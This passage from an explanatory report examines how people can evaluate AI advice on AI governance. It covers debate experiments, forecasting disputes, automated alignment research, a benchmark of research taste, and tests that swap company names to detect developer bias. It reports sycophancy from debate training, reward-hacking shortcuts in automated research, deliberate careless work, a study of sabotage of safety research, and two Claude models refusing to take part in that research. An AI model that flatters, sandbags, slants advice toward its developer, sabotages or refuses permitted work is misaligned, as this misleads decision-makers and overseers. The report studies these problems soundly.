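The people who read both arguments did no better than if they had simply accepted the AI's answer. In a larger experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then researched them online. They became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Research questions suggested by the same AI gave no overall advantage.

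Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with an AI beat both people and the AI alone. They suggest that participants may have succeeded partly by answering what they knew and trusting the AI on the rest. That raises the score but doesn't check the AI on questions only it can answer. The new experiments used older models and very simple methods, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to debate in general. But the experiments do provide a baseline for judging debate, which is how well people do by simply trusting the AI.

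### When the argument ends in a judgment call

Return to the firm that could earn 10 million by entering a market successfully or lose 5 million if it failed. Two AI systems debate whether it should enter. After several rounds they agree on the costs, the prices and the size of the market, and disagree only about the chance of success:

| Chance of success | Average result of entering | Recommendation |
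|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 million | enter |
| 25% | 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.25 million | stay out |

The judge cannot check the chance of success against a document such as an invoice. The AI systems can cite similar firms, but then they will disagree about which firms are similar. If their arguments are equally convincing, the judge is left with their prior estimate. A judge who initially put the chance of success at 50% will choose to enter, and one who put it at 25% will choose to stay out.

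Recchia and colleagues note that the ideal judge for a debate has neutral priors and doesn't know which answer the AI favors. Such a judge may be impossible to find for a well-known strategic dispute. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after talking to one, but people who started out skeptical of mainstream science gained less. Those claims could be checked against a large body of research, which a firm entering a new market doesn't have.

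Training an AI by rewarding it for winning debates can make the problem worse. The AI then has an incentive to agree with the judge, like a yes-man with a boss, except that an opponent is competing for the same approval.

Debate can still be useful if the evaluator doesn't insist on declaring a winner. In the example, it reduces a vague argument about strategy to one number, the chance of success, because entering is profitable on average only if that chance is above one third. The firm can then look for evidence about that chance, perhaps by opening a single trial shop. The evaluator should record the judge's estimate before and after the debate, and repeat the debate with judges who start from different views. If no judge's estimate changes, the debate has clarified the disagreement without showing which AI gave the better advice.

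## Can AI advice on AI governance and safety strategy be evaluated?

Debate settles little when judges start from different views and have nothing to check, and both problems are common when the subject is AI. A government might ask an AI whether to slow down AI development, or a foundation might ask which safety research to fund. These decisions have no close precedents to audit or replay, and some mistakes may be impossible to correct. The adviser is also the product of a company that could gain or lose from the decision.

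### Two views of the next few years

On November 10, 2026, two groups of researchers published very different accounts of where AI is heading. One was *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

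Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They want a broad set of defenses, with much more work on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

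Suppose an AI adviser tells a government to stop companies from training more capable models for a year. Evaluators from the two camps would probably grade that advice like this:

| | If AI will soon automate AI research | If institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | High, because the most dangerous step could come within months | Lower, because the effects will take time to spread |
| Main benefit | Time to make AI systems safe | Time to reform institutions, if anyone uses it |
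| Main gap | Other countries may carry on | Capable models are already widely available |
| Grade | Good | Weak |

The camps would also disagree about whether mistakes could be corrected. An evaluator in the first camp may think that one badly designed AI researcher could do permanent damage by building its successors. An evaluator in the second camp is more likely to expect time to notice a mistake and fix it.

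Waiting to see what happens may not settle the argument. Suppose the first camp puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year without a pause, and the second puts it at 0.5%. An evaluator who gives each view a 50% chance of being right, and then sees a year without a pause or a catastrophe, should still give the first view

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.995) ≈ 47%.

The same evaluator can learn more from forecasts of AI progress. If the first camp gives an 80% chance that AI will replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, the second gives 10%, and it doesn't happen, the evaluator should lower the probability of the first view from 50% to 18%. But the forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown. AI Forecast Ledger's news collection *The Wire* (2026) includes a report that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model because of safety concerns. If enough companies do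 the same, that assumption will fail and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

The evaluators' own views also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, but 1.7 is now their estimate. They were right to respond to new evidence, but they might have graded the same advice to pause quite differently three months apart.

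The most important evidence for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The published study was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so outsiders can't check all the evidence behind it.

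### AI research on measurable problems

Evaluators don't need to agree about the future to grade some kinds of safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to fix ten problems that existing tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

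1. Each agent reads earlier research and proposes a training method.
2. Another AI checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions.
3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the model, and the agents use the results to decide what to try next, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

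(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method that greatly improves results on one test but does nothing for another scores zero. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

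Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI's figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. The improvement on unseen tests is stronger evidence that the methods work.

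The researchers chose the ten problems, partly because good tests already existed, so none of this shows that an AI could have decided which problems to work on.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to giving strategic advice. It showed models 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, including some that lead on other tests.

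Even 60% may overstate what the best model can do. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, there would have been a 40% to 50% chance that at least one reached 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability.

Fable 5 also appears to be weaker than its average suggests at the comparison decision-makers usually need, between two ways of dealing with one problem. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage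 points.

Other tests show a similar gap between carrying out research and choosing its direction. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model beat human experts at choosing experiments when the results could be measured. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to be wary of using an AI judge to grade arguments about AI strategy.

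*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. None of the models met the institute's standard for its employees.

### What the expert labels are worth

A low score on *TASTE* counts against a model only if the researchers' preferences are a good guide to which research is worth doing. Each label comes from one of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. When they first rated the proposals independently, their preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

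Baig and colleagues then had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They kept only preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about, which raised agreement to 68%. They also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They measured agreement between researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, so the increase isn't just the result of one researcher persuading another.

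Only about 5% of the comparisons between proposals on the same question met both requirements. *TASTE* therefore tests models on cases where someone saw a clear difference, but many strategic choices are less clear. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected in a reply to *TASTE* that about ten minutes per proposal was too little time to form a considered opinion.

More time would resolve some of the researchers' disagreements about the proposals. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one was unaware of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, such as about how future AI systems will behave, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Careful reading would not resolve those, and the same kinds of questions divide evaluators of AI policy.

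Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree rather than how often they are right. A funder could learn more by paying for both proposals in some pairs, though someone would still have to judge which results mattered. The AI based its proposals on human-written ones that called for one or two people for four months and up to $15,000 a month in computing. At that scale, 20 pairs would cost up to $2.4 million in computing and occupy 40 to 80 researchers for four months.

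### Dividing the work

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) proposes giving AI the safety tasks that have a numerical score, while people decide which scores are worth improving. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment may let the researchers' mistakes through.

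This division would leave most AI strategy to people, because there is rarely a score for it. But a recommendation usually contains several claims, and an evaluator can check some of them even when nobody can grade the whole recommendation.

### Should a state license large training runs?

Suppose a US state asks an AI whether developers should need a license to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. It answers:

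> The state should require the license. Eight companies will announce training runs above the limit in the next year, and there is a 20% chance that Congress will override state laws like this one by then. Few companies would move their training to avoid it. The license would make a serious accident less likely, which is worth a three-month delay to new models.

An evaluator can split this into five claims:

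| Claim | Type | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Eight companies will announce large training runs | Checkable within a year | Count the announcements |
| Congress has a 20% chance of overriding the law | Checkable within a year | Apply a scoring rule |
| Few companies would move their training | Can be simulated | Ask lawyers and engineers to play the companies |
| A serious accident would become less likely | Factual, but no good test exists | Ask how much less likely, and why |
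| The reduction is worth a three-month delay | Value judgment | Leave it to elected officials |

The forecast about Congress concerns a real possibility. In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. The 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04 if Congress did not act within the year, and 0.8² = 0.64 if it did. An evaluator can learn little about the adviser from one forecast, so they should ask for several dozen.

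The evaluator can check the first two claims whether or not the state adopts the license, but can check a forecast of how quickly the licensing office would process applications only if the office exists. The two kinds of claim aren't fully separate, because a state license might itself push Congress to act.

People playing the companies would soon ask whether the license covers training in the state or selling models there. A company could avoid a training license by renting computers in another state, but that wouldn't help if the license covers sales. The AI's answer left this question out, and the state would need to settle it before voting. The exercise could not reliably predict how many companies would move, because its result would depend on what the players assume about costs.

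The fourth claim matters most and is the hardest to evaluate. Let r be the reduction in the chance of a serious accident, H the harm it would cause, and D the cost of the delay. The license is worth having if

r × H > D.

| Reduction in the chance of an accident | How much worse than the delay an accident must be |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 20 times |
| 1 percentage point | 100 times |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 times |

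Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 might accept the first row, and someone who expects slower change might accept the last. The evaluator can't tell who is right, but can require the AI to give its own figure and explain how the recommendation depends on it. If the AI says only "less likely", it can easily please both readers, because each will assume the number they already believe.

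A good record on the first two claims should add little confidence in the fourth, because an AI can be excellent at predicting what Congress will do without knowing how often training runs go wrong.

### Swapping the company that benefits

Developers take public positions on AI policy. AI Forecast Ledger lists, without details, a November 2026 report that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for slower AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace, according to *DW11's Shortform* (2026). In 2023, *AI Risks* warned that business revenue motivated some of the people arguing about AI policy.

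It is hard to say which answer on licensing would suit a large developer, because a license costs money and causes delays but may also keep out smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. A call for regulation could therefore be sincere, self-interested or both. An AI adviser could pick up its developer's view without anyone intending it, for example from company documents in its training data or from raters who work there.

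An evaluator can test for this by changing who benefits. The prompt describes the license and explains that one large developer already meets its requirements while another doesn't. The evaluator then swaps the two names, keeps everything else the same, and puts both versions to models from both developers. Suppose these are the results:

| Share of answers supporting the license | Developer A benefits | Developer B benefits |
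|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 70% | 55% |
| Developer B's model | 60% | 65% |

Developer A's model is 15 points more supportive when A benefits. A's better safety record could legitimately explain this, but then B's model should also be more supportive when A benefits, and it is 5 points less supportive. The difference between the two models is 15 − (−5) = 20 points, and with 400 answers for each figure, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10. The evaluator should also vary which company the prompt names first, because reversing the order of two proposals in *TASTE* shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

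The swap can't detect a bias that all developers share. If both companies would prefer no license, both models might argue against one regardless of who benefits. Asking about a similar license for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses could help reveal this shared bias, although people will disagree about whether the risks are comparable.

A model could also do careless work without changing its recommendation, so an evaluator should test effort as well as ability. For example, the evaluator could plant errors in a cost estimate for the license and compare how many the model finds when its developer would gain from the license and when the developer would lose.

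The UK AI Security Institute studied a more deliberate version of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. A state at least knows to ask someone else after a refusal, but it may act on a careless analysis.
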